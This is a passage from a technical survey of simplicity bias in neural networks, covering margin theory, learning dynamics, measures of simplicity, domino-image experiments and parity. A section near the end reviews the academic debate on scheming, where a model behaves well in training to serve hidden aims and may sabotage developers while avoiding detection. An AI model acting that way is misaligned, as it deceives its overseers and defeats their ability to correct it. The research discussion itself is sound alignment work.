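The rich-regime theorem of Morwani and colleagues describes a solution that has the largest margin relative to the weights, yet uses only the linear coordinate, x₁. If a unit that responds to positive examples through x₁ also puts some weight on the slab coordinate, x₂, its output rises at x₂ = +1 and falls by the same amount at x₂ = −1. A second unit with the opposite weight on x₂ can restore the balance, but the pair then has larger weights and the same average output as before, so the lowest score does not rise.

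Margin theory's prediction depends on how well the linear feature separates the classes. The theorem requires x₁ to be at least 1 from zero, while the nearest values of opposite classes on the slab coordinate are at most 1 apart, so the margin on that coordinate is at most 0.5. Suppose x₁ were only ±0.1 and the slab stayed the same. Under the paper's way of measuring weights, the best network that reads only x₁ has a margin of about 0.05. A network that reads only the slab can reach 0.1, with 40% of its units responding to x₂ = +1, 40% to x₂ = −1, and 20% giving a constant negative output. The solution with the largest margin must then make some use of the slab. So when the simple feature separates the classes only narrowly, which is when relying on it is most harmful, margin theory predicts that unlimited training should favour the complex feature.

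Training may not reach the largest margin, because gradient descent can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, prove that training reaches the largest margin on linearly separable data with a particular symmetry. They also show that a simple change to the data can make it converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin, which further training would not improve. In their XOR analysis, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove only that the solution training converges to is the best among nearby ones.

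The 2020 experiments also did not test the limit that the margin theorems describe, in which the scores go to infinity. Shah and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.01, which with cross-entropy corresponds to a typical score of about 4.6. Getting close to the limit can take extremely long. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated a network with just four hidden units and still had to raise the learning rate exponentially, because the gradients had become so small that training had almost stopped.

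Experiments with longer training suggest that it doesn't cure simplicity bias. The curved boundary did not appear in the two-dimensional example of Pezeshki and colleagues, and on the ten-class dominoes the photograph became harder to read from the network as training went on. Neither experiment rules out a change much later, but a change that needs vastly more training than anyone would run has little practical importance.

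### Learning in stages

Recent theory focuses on the order in which networks learn. The loss often stays flat for a while, drops suddenly, and then levels off again. The flat periods occur near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero but some direction still leads downhill. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives one explanation of simplicity bias for several types of network. It calls a solution simple if a network with few hidden units could compute it. If the gradient is zero at some solution in a small network, a larger network has a matching point where the gradient is also zero. For instance, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so together they act as one. A wide network can therefore behave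 like a network with one unit, then like one with two, and so on. For ReLU networks, this means learning functions with more and more bends. A slab feature needs more bends than a linear one, so this ordering agrees with the one based on counting thresholds.

Patterns are learned at different times because they grow at different rates. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, each pattern linking inputs to outputs grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the strength of the correlation. If the weights start at 0.0001 and the second pattern is half as strong as the first, the second is still only about 0.01 when the first reaches 1. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem with exact activation times in the limit of small starting weights. A pattern of strength σ becomes active at a time proportional to 1/(2σ), so a pattern ten times weaker takes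 ten times as long to appear. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) combines earlier analyses of two-layer networks into one framework that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss.

These results explain why the network learns the simple feature first, but they do not by themselves explain why it stops there. A network leaves a saddle because its current solution still makes errors that a more complex one could correct. When the digit is enough to classify every training image, learning it removes almost all the error, and the next stage of learning may never begin. If the digit failed on some images, we would expect the network to move on under the same theory. Extreme simplicity bias therefore requires both that the network learn the simple feature first and that this feature be accurate enough to end learning early.

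The theory also has gaps in the cases most relevant to the domino experiments. Zhang and colleagues work out the dynamics in detail for two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units and squared-error loss, partly by heuristic argument. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that the best route away from the first saddle favours one dominant direction in the deeper layers, but only suggests that later stages follow the same pattern. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls a proof for the whole of training an open problem, especially in deeper networks. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), the clean sequence of saddles cannot fully describe learning in larger and more complex settings, where it becomes entangled with noisy, high-dimensional effects.

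## What makes one feature simpler than another?

Researchers use at least five measures of simplicity, which sometimes give different rankings. Most rank a linear feature as simpler than a 7-slab feature, but they differ on whether a 5-slab feature is simpler than a 7-slab one. None can show that a digit is simpler than a photograph without first training a classifier. The choice of measure matters because the claim that networks prefer simple features is circular if the only evidence that a feature is simple is that networks prefer it.

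### Simple features and simple functions

Most of the measures apply to functions, and many different functions can use the same feature. For example, a network could use the linear feature by computing either x₁ or x₁ + 0.09 sin(100x₁) as its score. Both scores classify every example correctly because x₁ is always at least 0.1 from zero, but the second is far more complicated. We can rank features by comparing the simplest function of each that predicts the label as accurately as the feature allows. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Shah and colleagues to distinguish the simplicity of features from the simplicity of functions, and noted that the latter is more standard.

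A function that combines a linear feature with a slab feature usually has a more complicated decision boundary than one that uses the linear feature alone. A preference for simple functions could therefore explain why a network uses only one feature, which ranking the features by simplicity doesn't explain.

### Counting pieces and directions

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. For the synthetic features, this is the number of thresholds. The count depends only on the data, so anyone who builds a dataset from these features knows it in advance.

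There is no practical way to make this count for real images. The photograph in a domino consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions a single flat boundary can separate up to 3,073 typical points, whatever their labels. The count for a training set of 3,000 photographs would therefore be one, even if the labels were random. A meaningful count would have to cover all possible photographs of cars and trucks, and nobody knows what the boundary between the two looks like.

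Morwani and colleagues instead count the input directions that a model depends on. Nobody has to name the features beforehand, so the method also works on natural images. But it measures how much of the input a model uses, not how complicated that use is. A linear feature and a 7-slab feature each lie along one direction, so the count is the same for both. The theorems of Morwani and colleagues use a separate assumption about the shape of the boundaries to make one coordinate simpler than the rest.

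### Frequency

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves. A low-frequency function changes slowly as the input moves, and a high-frequency one changes back and forth over short distances. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs and compute the average frequency

C(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the size of the component with frequency k. They also use a version with polynomials in place of waves, weighted by their order.

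A single cosine wave that crosses zero midway between neighbouring intervals classifies every point of a slab feature correctly. Between −1 and 1, it completes about 2.3 cycles for a 5-slab feature and about 3.2 for a 7-slab feature. The linear feature needs only half a cycle of a sine wave. A polynomial needs order at least 4 for the 5-slab feature, 6 for the 7-slab feature and 1 for the linear feature, which equals the number of thresholds in each case.

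*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) describes the calculation as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation on images, even for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. A grid with just two values per pixel would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) developed other ways to measure frequency in image classifiers. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise a network's frequency overall but lower it near the examples of each class, so a single average can hide opposite trends.

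The frequency of a function is also different from the frequency content of an image, which is high when the image has fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) connect the two in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They gradually blend the coarse or the fine detail of one image into another, record how much a model's output changes, and divide the sensitivity to coarse detail by the sensitivity to fine detail. They tested this ratio on CLIP models, which match images to text. As they made one model's activation functions smoother, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure, based on the total change in output along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. In a larger model, the new ratio dipped once along the way. The ratio compares whole models, and using it to measure simplicity assumes that relying on coarse detail is simple.

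### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on bit strings is the average number of bits in a string that would change the output if flipped one at a time, taken over all strings. On ten bits, a function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, and parity has a sensitivity of 10. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) points out that for such functions sensitivity is mathematically related to other measures, including the depth of a decision tree and the degree of the Fourier expansion.

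Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extend the idea to images and text. They divide the input into tokens, which are image patches or numerical codes for pieces of words. They then add a little random noise to one token at a time and count how often the predicted class changes. In their experiments, transformers, the networks used in most language models, were less sensitive than several other architectures.

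We can apply this to the synthetic features by treating all 50 coordinates as one token and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the thresholds lie midway between intervals, the noise changes the predicted class of about 0.9% of examples for a classifier that uses the linear feature, 6.5% for a 5-slab feature and 13% for a 7-slab feature. This ranking appears only when the noise is small. Replacing the feature's value with a random one from the data, as in the randomisation test, would change the predicted class half the time for all three classifiers.

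Counting changes of class also avoids a weakness that Chang and colleagues found in measures based on how much the score changes. Multiplying every score by ten makes those measures ten times larger but doesn't move the decision boundary.

A classifier that uses many features can be less sensitive than one that uses a single feature. For example, noise of the same size would almost never change a majority vote over all 50 features in LMS-5, because about half of the features' votes would have to flip at once. By this measure the majority vote is simpler than the linear feature alone, yet the networks of Shah and colleagues learned to use only the linear feature. Low sensitivity therefore can't explain their result, though none of those networks was a transformer.

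Vasudeva and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on data in which two rules predicted the label equally well. One rule used a rare token that identified the class, and the other used a majority vote among many common tokens. In the first version of the data, each sequence had three copies of the rare token and the vote was three to two, so changing one token could overturn the vote but not the rare-token rule. In the second version, there was only one rare token and the vote was twelve to five, so changing one token could overturn only the rare-token rule. The transformer learned the rare-token rule in the first version and the vote in the second. The rare-token rule involved only two kinds of token in both versions, so a preference for rules with few ingredients would have led to the same choice each time.

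Sensitivity can also rank functions differently from every other measure here. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with at least one input string where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The function that returns the first bit has no such string. It depends on one coordinate, needs one threshold and takes a few words to describe, yet the theory implies that transformers should be effectively unable to learn it. Transformers do learn it on inputs of practical length.

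### Length of description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers approximate it by compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues list a function's outputs for all inputs in a fixed order and apply a Lempel–Ziv method, which gives a low value to strings with repeated patterns. They relate this complexity, K(f), to the probability P(f) that random weights produce the function f:

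P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. As complexity rises, the highest possible probability falls exponentially. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. The measures correlated with one another but differed in which regularities they picked up.

One standard Lempel–Ziv method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each made of the longest stretch that has already occurred plus one new symbol. If we record the class at 700 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with thresholds midway between the intervals, the linear feature takes three phrases, and the 5-slab and 7-slab features take five each. The slab features tie because their classes alternate at regular distances, so the string after the first full cycle is a copy of what came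 before. But networks trained on MS-(5,7) used the 5-slab feature and ignored the 7-slab ones, so this version of description length doesn't explain their choice. Another compression method might give the two slab features different lengths.

The method can't compare the simplicity of a domino's two halves either. The digit and the photograph agree on every training image, so classifying by either one produces the same string of labels. Compressing the labels also leaves out the computation needed to get from pixels to a label, which may be where the halves differ most.

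A newer approach measures how much information a learner needs from the labels. In prequential coding, the learner predicts each new label before seeing it, and the label takes more bits to encode if the learner gave it a lower probability. The extra bits used early on, compared with what the fully trained model would have needed, approximate the length of the model's description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to study how networks trade a longer description for a better fit. The same procedure could rank a digit and a photograph by simplicity, by training on each half of the image separately. But the ranking would depend on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built in, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge.

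### The measures side by side

The table gives the value for each feature in a pair, in the same order as the heading. The frequency, sensitivity and compression values come from the calculations above.

| Measure | Linear / 7-slab | 5-slab / 7-slab | Digit / photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | 1 / 6 | 4 / 6 | Cannot be counted |
| Directions used | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Needs trained classifiers |
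| Wave cycles from −1 to 1 | 0.5 / 3.2 | 2.3 / 3.2 | Too many pixels to calculate |
| Classes changed by noise | 0.9% / 13% | 6.5% / 13% | Needs trained classifiers |
| Lempel–Ziv phrases | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | Identical label strings |

The three synthetic features rank in the same order by number of linear pieces, frequency and sensitivity to noise, and that order matches which features the networks used. The three rankings agree partly because the features are so regular. Fitting more slabs into the same range raises the frequency and puts more points close to a threshold. We therefore can't tell from experiments with these features which of the three properties the networks respond to.

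### Does the bias come from the architecture or from training?

A network can favour simple functions before training starts, because most settings of its weights compute simple functions. Training can add a separate bias by reaching some functions sooner than others. Both effects could be present, and experiments on trained networks alone often can't separate them.

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They call this effect spectral bias. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) concludes that if a low-frequency function can fit the data, a network will learn it instead of a high-frequency one, because it learns low frequencies faster.

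Teney and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture by studying networks with random weights and no training. Nearly all of their ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With sine, Gaussian or tanh activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, lowered complexity, while adding units to each layer had no effect. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of common designs and not of neural networks in general.

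In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the bias toward simple functions survives training. They used tanh networks, whose bias they could weaken by starting from larger random weights. Each network learned a function of seven bits from 64 of the 128 possible inputs and then predicted the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias predicted much worse, even though they also fitted the training examples perfectly. The researchers could roughly predict the complexity of the learned functions from how often random weights produced functions of each complexity and how well such functions could fit the data.

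A modest change in bias matters so much because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate as K increases, so random weights are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

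These results suggest that much of the simplicity bias comes from the architecture, at least for small networks and functions of a few bits. But training also matters. In the proof by Shah and colleagues, the network ignores the slab feature because its gradients cancel during training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) finds that the architecture shapes the loss landscape that training has to search. Transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but only at very steep minima, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss.

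### The circularity objection

If we call the digit simpler because networks use it, then explaining their behaviour by a preference for simple features adds nothing to what we observed. No experiment could contradict the explanation, because whatever feature a network used would count as the simple one.

To avoid this, we need to rank the features before seeing which one a network uses. On synthetic data, we can rank them by the number of linear pieces, frequency, sensitivity to a chosen amount of noise or Lempel–Ziv complexity, because each depends only on the data and a stated rule. Shah and colleagues predicted from the number of pieces that networks would prefer 5-slab to 7-slab features. The prediction could have failed, so the result is evidence for it. We can also measure beforehand how well a probe can read each feature from an untrained network.

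The objection applies much more strongly to measures taken from a trained network. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) scores a feature by how much usable information about it is available across the layers of a trained model, so a feature that is easy to read throughout the network counts as simple. Such a score can describe how a model processes a feature, but training may have made the feature easy to read because the model relied on it. The score would then result from the preference it is meant to explain.

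Prequential coding also requires training, but it can avoid circularity if researchers train on each feature separately. They can then predict that a network offered two features will use the one it would have learned from less data on its own. This prediction depends on the type of network, but it could turn out to be false. The same is true of predictions based on complexity measured in networks with random weights. Teney and colleagues used this measure in an experiment with images that showed a digit beside a band of colour, either of which could predict the label. They adjusted the activation functions to vary the complexity of the untrained networks. After training, the least complex networks relied on the colour, while accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate level of complexity and fell above it.

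Even when every measure is fixed in advance, a weaker form of the objection remains, because a researcher with five measures to choose from can usually find one that agrees with the result. The best protection is to test cases where the measures disagree, as Vasudeva and colleagues did with rare and common tokens. A measure is also more convincing if it predicts when networks fail as well as when they succeed. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) provides this kind of evidence for sensitivity. When some input bits are noisy, the best rule for the noisy data is often less sensitive than the true rule, and transformers tend to learn the less sensitive one instead.

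### What differs between the halves of a domino

The domino images were meant to extend the synthetic result to real images, but the digit and the photograph differ in several ways besides the complexity of their boundaries, including contrast. MNIST digits are mostly white strokes on black, while many photographs have intermediate values throughout. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so doubling the difference between classes can double the gradient. A network could therefore favor the higher-contrast of two linear features, even though both need only one threshold.

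Handwritten digits also vary less within each class than photographs do. A typical handwritten zero resembles the average of all zeros, while the average of thousands of varied cars is a blur that probably looks much like the average truck. If every car image used the same photograph, and every truck image used another, a few pixels would be enough to tell the classes apart, and the photograph would become a linear feature. The photographs may be hard to classify because they vary so much, rather than because they show real objects.

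Variety also affects how many examples a network needs. A few zeros and ones may be enough to learn a rule that works on nearly all other zeros and ones, while a rule for cars and trucks has to cover many more cases. A network might rely on the digit simply because the digit rule starts working on new images sooner. Shah and colleagues fully ruled out a shortage of examples as an explanation only for their synthetic features.

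Researchers could test some of these explanations separately by fading the digits until both halves had equal contrast, or by limiting each class to a fixed number of photographs and seeing when networks begin to use them. The benchmark of Marty and colleagues includes a somewhat similar feature, a black-and-white pattern in the rightmost column of pixels of each image. The pattern comes from a set of random patterns whose size the researchers control. Enlarging the set makes the feature more complex without changing its position or contrast. But it also increases the variety of the patterns and the number of examples needed to learn them, so those two properties may be hard to separate from complexity.

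## Is it a preference for cheap computation?

A standard image classifier does the same amount of computation on every image, so relying on the digit saves no running time, even though "simple" often means quick to work out and a digit seems quicker to recognise than a vehicle. The ResNet50 that Shah and colleagues trained passes both halves of a domino image through every layer, whether or not the photograph affects the score. Relying on the digit could save time in a network with several exits, like the ones in *OccamNets* (2022), which can classify an easy image after fewer layers, but the domino networks had no such exits.

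Relying on the digit may instead save capacity. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, a network can classify by a linear feature using a single unit. A 5-slab feature takes at least three, because the score must bend three times to cross zero four times. The simpler rule may also need smaller weights, which helps if training penalises large ones. But the network that Shah and colleagues tested has 2,000 hidden units and computes all of them whichever feature it uses.

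### How many layers the answer needs

A network can reach its final answer in an early layer, even though the later layers still run. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth to measure how early this happens. After each layer, a simple classifier predicts the image's label from the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction stops changing.

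In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to study domino images. They trained a ResNet-18 on several pairings of datasets, then blanked out the top half of each image and measured accuracy from the bottom half. The table gives each dataset's average prediction depth in brackets.

| Top half | Bottom half | Accuracy with top half blank |
|---|---|---|
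| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

In the first five pairings, the network relied on the half with the lower prediction depth. The last result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An accuracy of 99% shows that the bottom half was enough for the network to answer correctly, but the network may still have used the top half.

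Depth therefore predicts the choice well, but these datasets also differ in contrast and variety, so depth may not be the cause. How easily a network learns a feature also depends on its architecture. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch whose position reveals the class. A fully connected network can easily learn to use the position, but a network that processes each patch separately and ignores its position can't.

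### A short program that training cannot find

Parity separates the meanings of "simple" more sharply. The label is whether the number of ones among certain relevant bits in a string is odd or even, which a one-line program can compute. The circuit is shallow too, since a network with one hidden layer of 3d/2 units can compute any parity of d bits, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) note in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Parity is also a slab feature. As the number of ones among k relevant bits goes from 0 to k, the class alternates at every step, which gives k + 1 intervals along a direction that the network has to discover.

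Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the relevant bits at random and trained a network with far more hidden units than it needed. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. A network that has identified every relevant bit but one still does no better than guessing, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. The paper also proves that the variance of the gradient across the 2ᵈ possible parities of d bits is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity produced the labels. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this result to a broad range of networks, loss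 functions and target functions, except when the input distribution is carefully tuned.

Parity is easier when only a few bits matter. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so about 20 examples are enough in principle to find the right subset. Gradient descent needs far more computation than that small number of examples suggests, and the amount grows roughly as nᵏ for k relevant bits out of n. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested strings of up to 30 bits with up to four relevant ones. Many types of network solved these problems within 100,000 steps in at least some runs. The error usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, although the weights had been improving steadily throughout.

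*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn even the harder parities in polynomial time, the theoretical standard for a practical number of steps, if it starts from specially designed weights that don't depend on which parity is correct. The difficulty therefore comes from standard training rather than from the function itself.

A table of memorised random patterns has almost the opposite properties. Suppose it lists 1,000 random strings of 50 bits, each with a random label. A network can store the table in one hidden layer, with one unit for each string. Gradient descent can usually fit such a table, just as it can fit images with random labels, but the trained network is useless for any string that isn't listed.

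| | Parity of an unknown subset of 50 bits | Table of 1,000 random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | About 50 bits plus a short program | More than 40,000 bits |
| Hidden layers needed | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden units | 75 are enough | 1,000 are enough |
| Standard training | Likely to stay at chance | Can fit the listed strings |

Parity is simpler by description length, but the table is easier to fit, and the two have the same depth. Shah and colleagues couldn't detect this difference in their experiments because their slab features were both short to describe and quick to learn.

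### Simplicity and speed in the debate about scheming

These distinctions matter in a debate about scheming, which is when an AI model behaves well during training to serve hidden aims. A schemer and an honest model could behave identically in training, so which one training produces may depend on the kind of solution it favours when several work equally well.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that a bias towards simplicity favours scheming models over honest ones. He imagines a model as knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Honest and scheming models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in their goals. If the developers want something complicated, an honest model's weights must specify it. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out what the developers want each time it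 runs. This reasoning takes place in the activations, so it doesn't make the weights more complex. It does add running time, so a bias towards speed counts against the schemer.

Hubinger doubts that speed will matter enough to prevent scheming. He points to language models trained to translate, where the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new text. He takes this as evidence that selecting for speed harms generalisation. But the experiment varied model size, and a smaller model also has fewer weights to describe, so the result doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of simplicity.

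*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) tentatively concludes that the disadvantage of extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act on that goal. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith compares the two effects with rough numbers. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence, and a schemer uses ten of them, or 0.1%, to decide to play along. Suppose also that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes a million weights, so a goal that avoids representing one saves at most 0.0001% of the model. The real saving is probably much smaller, because the schemer also has to understand honesty, and the weights only need to mark which concept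 is the goal.

The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows their relative influence on training. In a network of fixed size, the ten steps also take nothing away from the task if it leaves enough steps unused. Carlsmith acknowledges that some of the reasoning could run in parallel with useful work, and that both effects could be too small to matter compared with choices such as when to stop training.

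In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider another possibility, a patchwork of habits that each work in one kind of situation. A preference for speed may favour the patchwork, because applying a habit takes less reasoning than working out what to do from a goal. But a preference for simplicity may favour a single general goal, which could take fewer weights than many separate habits. Like the memorised table, the patchwork is quick to use but long to describe. Hubinger warns that most formal preferences designed to rule out schemers end up favouring something like a lookup table. The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* presents the more optimistic view that a well-tuned preference for speed could largely prevent scheming.

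### What the domino experiments can contribute

Hubinger illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. With the colours swapped, the classifier goes by colour, not shape. The domino images pose the same kind of choice. They support both sides' premise that training can consistently favour one of two equally successful rules, and that training accuracy doesn't reveal which.

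The domino experiments don't show whether training would favour a schemer. Using one half of a domino rather than the other saved no running time, so the result is no evidence that training penalises extra reasoning. It is also weak evidence for Hubinger's simplicity argument, which concerns how much information it takes to specify a goal. The digit is simple in a different sense: a simple boundary separates the classes. We can also infer little about which goals a planning system would acquire from an image classifier's reliance on one part of its input.

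The domino result is probably caused by gradient starvation once the network has learned the digit. This depends on the path that training takes, whereas the arguments from simplicity and speed compare finished models. The difference matters because a rule can be very short, as parity is, and still be out of reach for standard training. Carlsmith has a related doubt about simplicity. He is sceptical of predictions that follow from assuming training always finds the simplest long-term goal, which might be to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if hydrogen had nothing to do with the model's training. Hubinger makes a separate argument for scheming that does depend on the path, but the domino result doesn't show which goals gradient descent would reach first.

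### Models that write out their reasoning

Running time varies in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because each extra token takes another pass through the network. Training can therefore change how much computation the model uses. In experiments on parity, training increased the amount of computation.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples gave the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. These steps are easy to learn because each one depends only on the previous result and the next bit. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a one-token guess, which was right half the time. The researchers then switched to reinforcement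 learning, which rewarded correct answers. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the responses grew from 1 token to 50.

Training favoured the slower method because the model could learn it. The change follows from arithmetic. Before reinforcement learning, sampling 1,000 responses would give about 250 long ones, nearly all correct, and 750 short ones, of which 375 would be correct by luck. Long responses therefore make up 40% of the correct ones. If the model learns to imitate only its correct responses, the share of long ones rises from 25% to 40%, then to 57% in the next round, and keeps rising.

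*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that transformers learned larger parity problems, with 50, 75 or 90 relevant bits out of 100, when they had written steps to learn from. The number of examples needed rose almost in proportion to the number of relevant bits if the order of the steps varied between examples, but hardly depended on it if the order was always the same.

For scheming, this means that the cost of extra reasoning depends on how developers set the reward. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) writes the training objective as

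E[R] − λE[T],

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, T is the length of the reasoning, and λ is the penalty for each step. If developers reward only correct answers, λ is zero and nothing discourages unnecessary reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that models often write far too much on easy problems. Under such a reward, a schemer's extra reasoning would cost it nothing as long as it still had room to reach the right answer.

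Developers can penalise long reasoning. Hubinger suggests that favouring the shortest sufficient reasoning on each input could discourage scheming on easy inputs, where it would be wasted effort. But on inputs that need long reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to do well. The penalty may also not work as intended. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a reward for short reasoning. The model's reasoning at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but it later grew longer again, mainly in wrong responses.

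## Is the complex feature unlearned or only unused?

The complex feature can be either unlearned or learned but unused, depending mainly on how often the two features disagree in the training data. If they never disagree and the complex feature is much harder, as in the original domino images, a trained network contains little information about the complex feature. If they disagree on even 1% of training images, the network can learn the complex feature well but still give it too little weight in the last layer. Refitting that layer makes the network use the feature.

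### Decodability before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen measured what training does to two features that predict the label equally well. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to sort the images into seven classes. In one dataset, shape and colour each predicted the class perfectly and texture was irrelevant. In another, shape and texture each predicted the class perfectly and colour was irrelevant. They then fitted linear probes on images in which all three features varied independently.

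In untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training on two redundant features favoured whichever came earlier in that order. When shape was paired with colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so, but shape was more decodable than texture when those two were paired. Both architectures gave the same order, so decodability before training predicted which feature training would favour.

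Training sometimes made the losing feature harder to decode than it was in an untrained network. In AlexNet, training on shape and colour had this effect on shape in the last convolutional layer and the layer after it. Training on shape and texture had the same effect on texture in the last convolutional layer. Training had removed some information about a feature that correctly predicted the label of every training image. The same networks also lost information about features unrelated to the label, so training can suppress a redundant feature much as it suppresses an irrelevant one.

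A second experiment used 32-bit strings in which half the bits carried a linear feature and the other half carried an XOR feature, which depends on whether two particular bits differ. When the network relied on the linear feature, probes could not reliably decode the XOR feature. A probe with its own hidden layer did only slightly better than a linear one, so the network had probably not stored the XOR feature in a form that linear probes miss. Probes could still recover individual bits from the XOR half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about those bits without computing the XOR feature from them.

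Similarly, a network's activations might contain edges and colours from a photograph of a truck without containing anything that distinguishes trucks from cars.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks learn the complex half of a domino image when they do not rely on it. They put a 0 or a 1 in the top half and used three pairs of classes for the bottom half: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, and cars and trucks. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top digit agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images. For each combination, they trained a ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 passes through the data.

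Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of top and bottom half the network classifies least accurately. It was 0% for all three pairings when the digit agreed with the label in every training image.

A score of 0% shows that the digit outweighs the other half, but the other half may still be represented and may even affect the output. Suppose the last layer computes

z = 4d + v,

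where d is +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for 0, v is +1 for a dress and −1 for a coat, and a positive z means "dress". A 0 above a dress gives −4 + 1 = −3, which is wrong. A 1 above a coat gives 3, which is also wrong. This network gets every mismatched image wrong even though v identifies the garment perfectly.

Now suppose someone refits only the last layer on images in which all four combinations are equally common. The digit no longer helps predict the label, so the best weight on d is zero. The refitted layer uses v alone and classifies every image correctly.

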